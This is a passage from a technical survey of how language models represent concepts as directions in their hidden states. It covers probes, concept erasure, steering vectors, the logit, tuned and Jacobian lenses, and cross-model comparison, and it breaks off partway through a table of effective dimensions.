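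The sum of scaled differences that Nguyen and Leng use is based on the assumption that each scaled difference uᵢ has a probability density proportional to exp(κ m·uᵢ), where m is the concept's true direction and κ measures how tightly the differences cluster around it. The log-likelihood is then κ m·Σuᵢ plus a constant, so it is largest when m points along Σuᵢ. This estimate differs from the difference of means only because it gives every pair of texts the same weight.

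In Llama-2 chat models, the two estimates were very similar in the middle and later layers, even with only six question-and-answer examples. Both were much further from the first principal component, another common choice. Nguyen and Leng also used their truthfulness direction to pick the true answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. Its accuracy averaged 62.3% over three model sizes, compared with 60.7% for the principal component. Because this comparison was with the principal component rather than a plain average, it doesn't show that rescaling the differences improves on averaging them.

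### Removing a concept

We can also look for the subspace whose removal makes a concept undetectable. Removing a subspace means subtracting the hidden state's projection onto it. In the example, removing (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which is 1 or −1 equally often in both languages, so no probe can tell the languages apart. Removing the probe direction (1, −1) leaves the sum of the two coordinates, which averages 0 for English and 3 for French. Thresholding this sum at 1.5 still classifies six of the eight texts correctly.

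A concept can remain decodable after we remove a probe direction that detects it perfectly. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe after each removal and removes its direction too. Removing the difference-of-means direction makes the two class means equal, so logistic regression can then do no better than predict the overall class frequencies. A non-linear probe might still detect the concept.

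Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, split the hidden state into a part inside the concept subspace and a part in its orthogonal complement, which contains all the directions orthogonal to that subspace. If P is the projection onto the complement, then

h = (I − P)h + Ph.

Their four criteria for a good split are:

- **Erasure:** the complement contains no information about the concept.
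- **Encapsulation:** the concept subspace contains all the information about it.
- **Containment:** the concept subspace contains no other information about the next word.
- **Stability:** the complement keeps all the other information about the next word.

Correlations between concepts make erasure hard to measure. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which 70% of verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk", while "go" and "walks" never occur. One coordinate of the hidden state represents grammatical number (singular or plural), and the other represents which verb it is. Removing the first coordinate seems to achieve nothing, because the verb still reveals the number, and so the remaining coordinate contains all 0.88 bits of information about it. Reducing that information to zero would require removing the verb coordinate as well.

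They combine the complement part of one text's hidden state with the concept part of an independently chosen text's hidden state. The model then computes next-word probabilities from the combined state. If the split is correct, the complement part can't be used to predict whether the model will favor a singular or plural verb, because the second text, chosen at random, determines that.

Guerner and colleagues applied these criteria to subspaces found with LEACE, a standard method for removing linearly decodable information. They used final hidden states, from which the model directly computes next-word probabilities. For verb number in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, a single direction scored 0.78 and 0.76 for erasure, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.52 and 0.55 for encapsulation. Across all the concepts, including opinions in restaurant reviews, the average scores were 0.64 for erasure and 0.50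 for encapsulation.

This imperfect direction was still enough to control verb number. When Guerner and colleagues replaced the concept part of a text's representation with the concept part from a text of the desired number, the models gave the desired verb form a higher probability than the alternative almost as often as they had originally done for the correct form. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in a small French GPT-2. They attribute the failure to the model, which had fewer parameters and less training data than the English ones.

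### Swapping a concept

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the subspace by intervening on the model directly. It takes the hidden states of a base text and a source text, rotates both, replaces a block of coordinates in the first with the same block from the second, and rotates back:

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source].

Here R is the rotation, and Π keeps only the chosen block. Researchers fix the block's size in advance, then train R so that the model's output after the swap matches the concept's value in the source text.

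A direction that works well for adding may work badly for swapping. In the example, if the base is the English state (2, 1) and the source is the French state (1, −1), swapping the first coordinate, which is the difference-of-means direction, gives (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) scores this state 0, which is on the English side. The first coordinate also contains variation unrelated to language, and the swap copies that too. Swapping along (1, −1) gives (2.5, 0.5), which scores 2 and is on the French side.

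If a DAS swap works on new texts, changing the subspace can change the output as intended, but the model may not normally use that subspace. Suppose the first coordinate tracks the concept but has no effect on later layers, while the second affects the output but is 0 for every real text. Replacing the component of the base (−1, 0) along (1, 1) with that of the source (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, which never happens with real text.

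Tang and colleagues used swaps to study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. In the corrupted version, they destroyed the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. They then copied parts of the hidden state at layer 30 from the clean run into the corrupted one. They derived the concept subspace from the cross-covariance over 34 relations.

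| Part copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Its complement | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Entire hidden state | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The model's accuracy on the clean prompts was 66.0%, so the concept subspace recovered 78.8% of the gap. Tang and colleagues also copied the concept part from a prompt about a different relation. The model then gave the other relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without any intervention. The rate was 2.3% with random subspaces of the same size and 3.3% with subspaces estimated from unrelated tasks.

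This is strong evidence that the subspace affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents the relation. The clean and corrupted prompts ended with the same query, so the copied part may already contain "Paris" rather than "capital of". Layer 30 is also the third-to-last layer, not a middle one. Copying the whole hidden state had almost no effect up to layer 14, and the effect rose steeply only after layer 21. A stricter test would copy the concept part from a prompt with the same relation but a different country. If the model still answered the original query correctly, the subspace would have to represent the relation.

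### Concepts that form a circle

Some concepts have a subspace but no single direction. According to Lee and colleagues, the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier appears in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, along with one for the months of the year. An ideal circle of weekdays has the form

h(d) = c + r[cos(2πd/7) u + sin(2πd/7) w],

where d runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, c is the center, r is the radius, and u and w are orthogonal unit vectors. The seven class means span just two dimensions, compared with six for seven values in general position.

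The coordinate along u isn't enough to tell all the days apart. With r = 1 and c = 0, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday are at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday are at −0.90. This coordinate only measures how close a day is to Monday. Tilting the direction separates the pairs, but then days from opposite sides of the circle are next to each other. With both coordinates, linear probes can identify every day, because each day scores higher than the others along the direction from the center toward it.

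Steering has a similar problem, because no single vector moves every day forward by one. Moving from Monday to Tuesday requires adding (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Thursday to Friday requires adding (0, −0.87). Rotating the plane by about 51 degrees works for all seven days.

Kumar and colleagues tested shapes like this in arithmetic. They gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B addition and multiplication problems with numbers up to 99, and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign in five layers. They used the class means to estimate subspaces for 108 concepts, such as the units digit of the answer or the carry. The concept was decodable by their criterion in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. The typical subspace had nine dimensions, and most pairs of subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict.

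Among several shapes compared on 1,457 cases, a helix with changing radius fit best in 1,208, a combination of two circles in 230, and a single circle in only four. The cases include repeats with rescaled or otherwise adjusted hidden states. The linear part of a helix makes sense for a quantity like a sum, which keeps growing while its last digit repeats.

Many of these shapes may come from related concepts. For example, the answer to 23 × 17 ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. The average hidden state for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the hidden states for 21 and the other products of units digits that end in 1. A probe for the last digit would succeed even if the model represented only these products. Kumar and colleagues removed the subspaces of such related concepts and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the concept's own only if the evidence for it became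 stronger after the removal. By this strict rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from a related concept.

To test whether the model uses a subspace, the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state inside it with that part's average. This lowered the share of correct answers by 12.6 percentage points on average. Replacing only the part along the directions the fitted shape occupies, of which there are at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points. In five of the six combinations of model and task, the largest effect was at the middle layer. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all the tests, which required the concept to be decodable, to have a well-supported shape of its own, and to affect the output.

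The number 46 depends on thresholds and the list of related concepts, so it isn't a good estimate of how many concepts the models use. Shapes that came from related concepts affected the output about as often as the others (42% against 41%). But the gap between 89% and 46 cases shows that decodability alone establishes little.

### Why does steering work for some concepts and not others?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. One behavior was preferring immediate rewards, and one of its questions offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun recorded the hidden states at layer 13 for 250 questions, each followed once by the answer that matched the behavior and once by the other answer. Braun then added the difference between the means of these two sets to the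 model's hidden states while it answered 500 new questions.

On average, steering made the target behavior more likely, but for about a third of the questions it made the behavior less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

Behaviors tended to be easier to steer when the individual differences in the training data had high cosine similarity to their average, and when the two kinds of answer separated well along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behavior. A concept represented as a circle would be an extreme case.

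Braun also found that a linear classifier could completely separate the two kinds of answer, even for behaviors where they overlapped along the steering direction. The small example shows how this can happen. In the experiment, though, complete separation was almost guaranteed, because he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 hidden states he trained them on. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

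Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well and mostly succeeded on the same behaviors. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behavior. But all the formats shared the same test questions, and the answers to some of these may have been hard to change with any vector.

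Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖δ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where δ is the difference of means and tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the hidden states for the two kinds of answer. In the language example, it is 9/(3 + 3) = 1.5. Across all models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they measured as the change in the answers' logit difference per unit of steering strength. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset, so the ratio could also help in choosing a layer.

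To find out why, they built artificial hidden states with a known concept direction and added noise from other features. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The ratio was almost unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped.

Part of the correlation in real models may come from the length of the steering vector. If researchers add the vector at its full length, as Braun did, a longer vector causes a larger change at the same steering strength, and its squared length is also the numerator of the ratio. Vector length can't easily explain Braun's finding that better-aligned differences led to fewer failures, because making a vector longer doesn't by itself reverse a change in the wrong direction. Both studies measured only the logits of multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how well the predictors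 work for longer texts.

Some steering failures depend on the individual prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classified the prompts where steering didn't produce the target word. In the most common type, 30–90% of the failures, the prompt's hidden state had a negative projection onto the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt, though some of these prompts may have just needed stronger steering. In another 10–27%, the later layers were very sensitive to small changes in the hidden state, and steering had almost no consistent effect.

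## How can output words be given directions in the middle layers?

Class averages, probes and swaps all require texts labelled for a particular concept. Word vectors don't, and every token already has a word vector, but a vector such as γ(queen) is made for the final hidden state. A lens connects an earlier layer to the word vectors, so that one can score every token in the vocabulary at that layer too. The three main lenses differ in what they assume about the layers between that layer and the final hidden state.

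### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, ignores the layers in between. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix U directly to the hidden state of layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U norm(h_ℓ)).

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so this is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

The additions give all layers a common set of coordinates, but the model can still use different directions for the same concept at different depths. A later layer can read a concept along one direction and write it along another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to align with the word vectors.

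In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word is often just the last input token. It also systematically overestimates the probability of some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction over many texts diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

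Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The vector b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_ℓ corrects for changes in direction between layers. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model tested.

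But training on the final prediction rewards the lens for using anything in the hidden state that correlates with the answer, whether or not the model uses it. It doesn't reward the lens for showing intermediate steps. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared the lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of their prompts, "Mars" is an intermediate step toward the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. In the first third of the network, A_ℓ was nearly the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text.

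The correction doesn't always help with prediction-like readouts either. *LatentLens* (2026) tried the tuned lens on the hidden states of image patches in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The share of interpretable readouts rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and fell in the other three.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). It measures how the later layers respond to small changes in the hidden state, instead of training a correction.

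The first is to compute a Jacobian. A slight change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the final hidden state at that position and, through attention, at later positions t′. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is the matrix describing this effect for very small changes. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th final coordinate per unit of change in the j-th coordinate at layer ℓ.

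The second step is to average these matrices over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

A Jacobian computed on one text depends on how the model is using a concept in that text. Averaging Jacobians across texts is meant to keep only the general effect of a change in the hidden state on which words the model is likely to output, now or later.

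The third step carries each word vector back through the average. J_ℓ h_ℓ is an approximate final hidden state, so the lens is

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Apart from the normalisation, token y's score is γ(y)·(J_ℓ h_ℓ), which equals (J_ℓᵀγ(y))·h_ℓ. The J-lens vector of y is therefore

v(y) = J_ℓᵀγ(y),

where γ(y) includes the gains of the final normalisation. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

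According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fitting the J-lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the number of dimensions. For gpt-oss-20b, that would be 2,880 backward passes per prompt, but they can be batched, and the lens needs to be fitted only once per model. A thousand prompts may be more than necessary, since ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses in Anthropic's tests.

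### The four words at an earlier layer

The four-word example works here too if we leave out normalisation and attention. Suppose that in half of all texts, the layers after ℓ have the Jacobian [1, 2; 0, 1], and in the other half they have the identity matrix. The average is

J = [1, 1; 0, 1].

Let the hidden state after "Vive la" be (−1, 2) at this layer. J turns it into (1, 2), the context embedding we used earlier for this text.

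| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit-lens score | J-lens vector | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 3) | 4 |

The logit lens ranks "roi" first, but the J-lens ranks "reine" first, as the final layer does, because it accounts for the later layers adding some of the second coordinate to the first.

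The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine" are now both (1, 1). Multiplying by Jᵀ keeps parallel steps parallel, so if a concept has a common direction γ̄_W among the output words, it also has a common direction Jᵀγ̄_W among the J-lens vectors, unless Jᵀ maps γ̄_W to zero. This gives a probe direction at every layer for each concept with good word pairs, without any labelled texts.

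### What does the average capture?

Averaging hides effects that differ between texts. If a change makes "queen" more likely than "king" in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect it.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the average to linear regression. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution and the final state is a function f of the hidden state, then

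E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h, so under these assumptions the J-lens is the best linear approximation of the later layers.

The equation holds only if f depends on nothing else that correlates with h. In a transformer, this condition usually fails because the final state also depends on hidden states at other positions. Fitting a correlation can therefore give a different result from measuring a causal effect. Suppose a coordinate at position t tracks the language of the text, but the later layers get the language from an earlier position. Regression would give this coordinate weight because it predicts the output, but its Jacobian would be zero because changing it has no effect.

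The same equation motivates an extension to words of several tokens, such as "blackmail", which have no unembedding vector of their own. For each of about 12,700 common words w, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that end just before w would appear. They recorded the average hidden state μ_w at the end of these passages and computed

(Σ + cI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages and c is a small number that stabilises the inverse. This is the direction from linear discriminant analysis for separating texts about to continue with w from other texts. It approximates a J-lens vector only if the equation roughly holds, and because it comes from a correlation, it shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

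Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompts where the intermediate concept was known and appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions but large for mental arithmetic and for prompts in other languages. On the factual questions, removing the concept's J-lens direction from the hidden state changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, and the tuned lens was the best. A lens can therefore be good at revealing intermediate steps but poor at predicting the next word, so next-word accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a lens.

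The difference also appears in a small open model. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. The computation in the layers that follow may be too nonlinear for an average Jacobian to approximate, or the early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that the errors from nonlinearity and from non-normal hidden states both shrink toward the last layer. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

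They also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average, and in many of these t and t′ are the same or close together. When they used only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, the intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. With only the top 1%, the number fell to 16.5, so the weaker pairs aren't just noise.

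### Why the J-space is not a subspace

gpt-oss-20b has about 70 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its J-lens vectors probably span the whole space. Calling their span the subspace of things the model could say would then include every hidden state. In the toy model, "queen" and "roi" alone already span the plane.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict which combinations count. The J-space at a layer is the set of all points

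a₁v(y₁) + … + a_k v(y_k), with every aᵢ ≥ 0,

for any choice of k tokens. They usually take k to be at most 25, because they found about that many J-lens vectors to be meaningfully active at once. For a fixed choice of tokens, the points form a cone, and the J-space is the union of the cones for all possible choices.

With k = 1, the toy model's J-space consists of three rays from the origin, through (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). It isn't a subspace, because it contains neither (−1, −1) nor the sum (1, 1) + (2, 3) = (3, 4). A hidden state's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to the state, and is usually only a small part of the state.

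Gurnee and colleagues find this component with an algorithm that looks for a few J-lens vectors whose non-negative combination comes close to the hidden state. More than one combination may fit. In the toy model, (2, 3) is the vector for "reine" but also the sum of the vectors for "queen" and "roi". The shorter description seems more natural here, but with tens of thousands of similar word vectors, it may be hard to tell which concepts the model is combining.

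The J-space also depends on the origin of the unembedding space, which the model's predictions don't determine. Adding the same vector a to every γ(y) adds Jᵀa to every J-lens vector. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the cones move. The toy model's "king" has a J-lens vector of zero, so it contributes no ray, but after a shift it would have one. Differences between J-lens vectors don't have this problem, and Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, avoid it by subtracting the average vector before comparing models. (They use "J-space" for the arrangement of the J-lens vectors themselves, not for the union of cones.)

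### Reading, steering and swapping

One can read a single concept from a hidden state h by taking its inner product with the concept's vector, v(y)·h. Gurnee and colleagues steer toward the concept by adding a multiple of the same vector, h + αv(y), and remove it by subtracting the hidden state's projection onto v(y).

They also swap concepts. If s is the source token and t the target, they find the combination c_s v(s) + c_t v(t) that comes closest to the hidden state and exchange the two coefficients. The rest of the hidden state doesn't change, so the result is

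h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v(t) − v(s)).

A swap thus amounts to steering along the difference between two J-lens vectors, with a strength that depends on how active each one is. In the toy model, the hidden state for "Vive la" is

(−1, 2) = 3v(roi) − 4v(queen).

Swapping "roi" for "queen" gives 3v(queen) − 4v(roi) = (−1, −5). Before the swap, "roi" scores 2 more than "queen", and afterwards "queen" scores 5 more than "roi". The strength of the swap again depends on the origin. If we first subtract (0, 1) from all four unembedding vectors, which leaves the predictions unchanged, the same swap moves the hidden state by 5 instead of 7.

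When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" with "China" likewise changed its answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. *J-Space* reports that, in a larger set of such tests, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. J-lens vectors therefore often affect the answer as intended, but they give far from complete control over a concept.

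### Measuring vectors used as steering vectors

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the J-lens directions as covectors, or members of the dual space. Adding a J-lens direction to a hidden state is the same type mismatch as adding a probe direction in the last layer.

The side effects are similar too. To first order, adding v(s) changes the score of each token y by an average of v(y)·v(s) over texts. In the toy model, adding v(queen) = (1, 1) raises "queen" by 2, but raises "roi" by 3 and "reine" by 5. To change only gender, we need a vector whose dot product with the language direction (1, 2) is zero, such as (2, −1). Adding this vector raises "queen" and "reine" by 1 each and leaves "king" and "roi" unchanged.

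We can also get (2, −1) from the last layer. The steering direction for gender there is (1, −1), and J turns (2, −1) into (1, −1). In general, if J is invertible, probe directions and steering directions have to travel back in different ways:

probe direction at layer ℓ = Jᵀγ̄_W, and steering direction at layer ℓ = J⁻¹λ̄_W.

This preserves the product of any probe direction with any steering direction. So if a steering direction leaves language unchanged in the last layer, its counterpart at layer ℓ does too, to first order and on average. The J-lens method uses Jᵀ for both probe and steering directions.

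The justification for adding v(y) is that, among all changes of a given length to the hidden state, a change along v(y) raises the score of y the most. In the toy model, a change along (2, −1) would have to be about three times as long as v(queen) to raise the score of "queen" by the same amount, and a change that large might move the hidden state outside the range where the linear approximation works. J-lens steering therefore relies on ordinary length being a good measure of how big a change is, and it has side effects on similar words.

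Length depends on the coordinates. Murphy and Brostow give the rule for an invertible change of coordinates M, with the later layers adjusted to compensate:

h → Mh, J → JM⁻¹, v → M⁻ᵀv.

The products v·h don't change with the coordinates, but the products v(y)·v(s) generally do. With M = diag(1, 10), the vector for "queen" becomes (1, 0.1) and the vector for "roi" becomes (1, 0.2). Adding the "queen" vector to the hidden state now raises the score of "queen" by 1.01 and the score of "roi" by 1.02, instead of by 2 and 3. Replacing v(s) with Σv(s), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, removes this dependence. Σ changes to MΣMᵀ, so Σv(s) transforms like a hidden state and the products v(y)·(Σv(s)) stay the same.

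Once RMSNorm's gains are moved into the neighbouring weight matrices, it allows only changes of basis that are rotations or a common rescaling. These preserve angles, so Murphy and Brostow treat the angles between a network's J-lens vectors as well defined. This doesn't make v(y) the right vector for changing a concept in isolation, since using it has the same side effects in every rotated version of the toy model.

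### Do different models have the same arrangement?

Normalisation can fix the angles within one network, but it can't make them match across separately trained networks. To test whether they match, Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, including Pythia, Llama-3 and Qwen3. For each model, they computed the cosines between the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words, then measured how similar the resulting tables of cosines were between models of different families. Their measure is 1 for proportional tables and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

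| Vectors compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors, first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors, 87% of the way through | 0.78 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors with the word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

The similarity between different models' J-lens vectors is 0.78. Much of this comes from the word vectors, since the unembedding vectors alone reach 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained unembedding matrix, the similarity was 0.57, so training the layers adds about 0.21. Removing the part that word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors could predict lowered the original similarity only to 0.72, which makes it unlikely that the models agree just because they all learned the same simple word statistics. The hidden states agreed about as well as the J-lens vectors, at 0.76.

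They then tested whether J-lens vectors still work when transferred to another model. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. For each of the 300, they compared how the transferred vector and the receiving model's own J-lens vector affected about 2,500 further words. In late layers, the average correlation between these effects was 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear. In the middle layers, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.85. The rotation therefore reached 92% of the linear map's correlation in both cases.

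The transfer also works from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which can process images. When they added the result to one half of a picture showing two dogs, the model identified an elephant in that half only. Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, such changes succeeded in 92% of tests.

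This is strong evidence that separately trained models share more geometry than their predictions require, since even models with equal predictions could have different angles. It fits well with Marconato and colleagues' suggestion that training or the architecture favours some of the equivalent models. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models recover the same relations among concepts because they all learn about the same world, but they haven't tested this. Similar training methods could also contribute.

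The rotation test also relies on the assumption about length, because it adds J-lens vectors directly to hidden states. Murphy and Brostow show that two models have the same pattern of side effects exactly when rotating one model's centred J-lens vectors and rescaling them all by the same factor gives the other's. The test result therefore shows that J-lens steering has similar side effects in different models, but it doesn't establish whether a vector that changes only one concept would transfer equally well.

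### Behaviour away from real hidden states

A Jacobian describes how the network responds to a small change in any direction, including directions in which the hidden states of real texts never vary. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) object in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that the J-lens therefore depends partly on how the network would behave in states it never reaches.

Suppose the second coordinate of the hidden state at some layer is 0 for every real text. The second coordinate of each J-lens vector then depends entirely on how the later layers would respond to hidden states that don't occur. Two networks could therefore behave identically on all real texts but have different J-lens vectors. Their readouts would still match for each real hidden state in this example, because the coordinate that differs is multiplied by 0. If the real hidden states lie on a curved surface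 instead of a flat one, the readouts can differ too.

Mackey and colleagues prove that such differences are possible under mild conditions. In a small test on a real model, the readout changed while the output stayed almost the same. The logit lens and ordinary linear probes don't have this weakness, because they depend only on the hidden states that real texts produce.

The lens became much worse at recovering intermediate concepts when Mackey and colleagues kept only the part of each Jacobian that belongs to directions in which real hidden states vary. They tested this on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, to remove the part that depends on states the models never reach. In the middle and late layers, much of the part they kept cancels out in the average. The part they removed was highly informative. They suggest that training shapes it too, since the network learns a fairly simple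 function that extends beyond the states it has seen.

The objection therefore doesn't undermine the J-lens for exploring ordinary trained models. It matters more for safety monitoring, where a readout that lacks a word such as "deceive" would be weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard the lens as sufficient for monitoring either, partly because a plan may involve concepts without a single-token name. The swap results also hold, because they come from running the model itself, although the swaps may create hidden states that no text would produce.

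## How much of the hidden state lies along output-word directions?

A J-lens readout ranks the words that a hidden state supports, but it doesn't show how much of the hidden state those words account for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the word directions active at any one time explain at most about 10% of the variance of the hidden states. The rest may still affect the output, either through the final normalisation or because later layers transform it.

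### Directions that the output barely reads

Adding a vector to the context embedding has no effect on the prediction if the vector is orthogonal to every difference between word vectors. Such directions don't count toward a model's effective complexity, and LLaMA-2 has none. But a model can have directions along which all word vectors have almost the same coordinate, so even a large change to the context embedding along them barely affects the prediction.

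A singular value decomposition finds these directions. We subtract the average word vector from each word vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. Decomposing this matrix gives orthogonal directions, each with a singular value. If we move the context embedding one unit along a direction, the singular value is the Euclidean length of the resulting vector of logit changes, ignoring any change common to all words.

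Suppose the four words in the toy model have a third coordinate, 0.01 for "king" and "reine" and −0.01 for "queen" and "roi". The singular values are then 1.62, 0.62 and 0.02, the last for the third coordinate. If the context embedding of "Long live the" changes from (−1, −1, 0) to (−1, −1, 10), the third coordinate accounts for 98% of the new embedding's squared length, but the probability of "king" rises only from 64% to 68%.

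A coordinate that the unembedding reads only weakly can have a larger effect through the final normalisation than it has directly. RMSNorm, without its gains, turns (−1, −1, 0) into (−1.22, −1.22, 0) and (−1, −1, 2) into (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). The third coordinate takes up part of the fixed length, so the other two shrink. The probability of "king" falls from 71% to 54%, but the ranking of the four words stays the same. A neuron that writes along such a direction can therefore make the model less confident without favouring any particular word.

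A component that is invisible in the middle layers can also become visible later. If a later layer adds the third coordinate to the first, the third coordinate affects the choice between "king" and "queen", even though it hardly shows up in the logit lens. The J-lens detects this effect unless it cancels out in the average over texts.

### Near the predicted word and far from it

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how hidden states vary relative to the word the model is about to predict. The study, from August 2026, covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Guda takes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and splits it into four orthogonal parts:

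1. The prediction part is the projection onto the unembedding vector of the most probable next token.
2. The leading part is the projection of what remains onto the few directions in which the prompts differ most.
3. The second part is the projection onto the next few directions of this kind.
4. The far part is everything else.

To estimate how many dimensions a part effectively uses, Guda calculates the participation ratio,

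PR = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²,

where the sᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals k if k components have the same variance and the others have none. For the word vectors in the original toy model, the two variances are 0.65 and 0.10, so the ratio is 1.29.

One set of prompts consists of 14 questions with one-token answers, each worded in 16 ways, and another consists of 96 story openings. These are the effective dimensions for six of the models:

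| Model | Width of hidden state | Leading part, questions | Second part, questions | Far part, questions | Leading part, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 48.2 | 17.5 |
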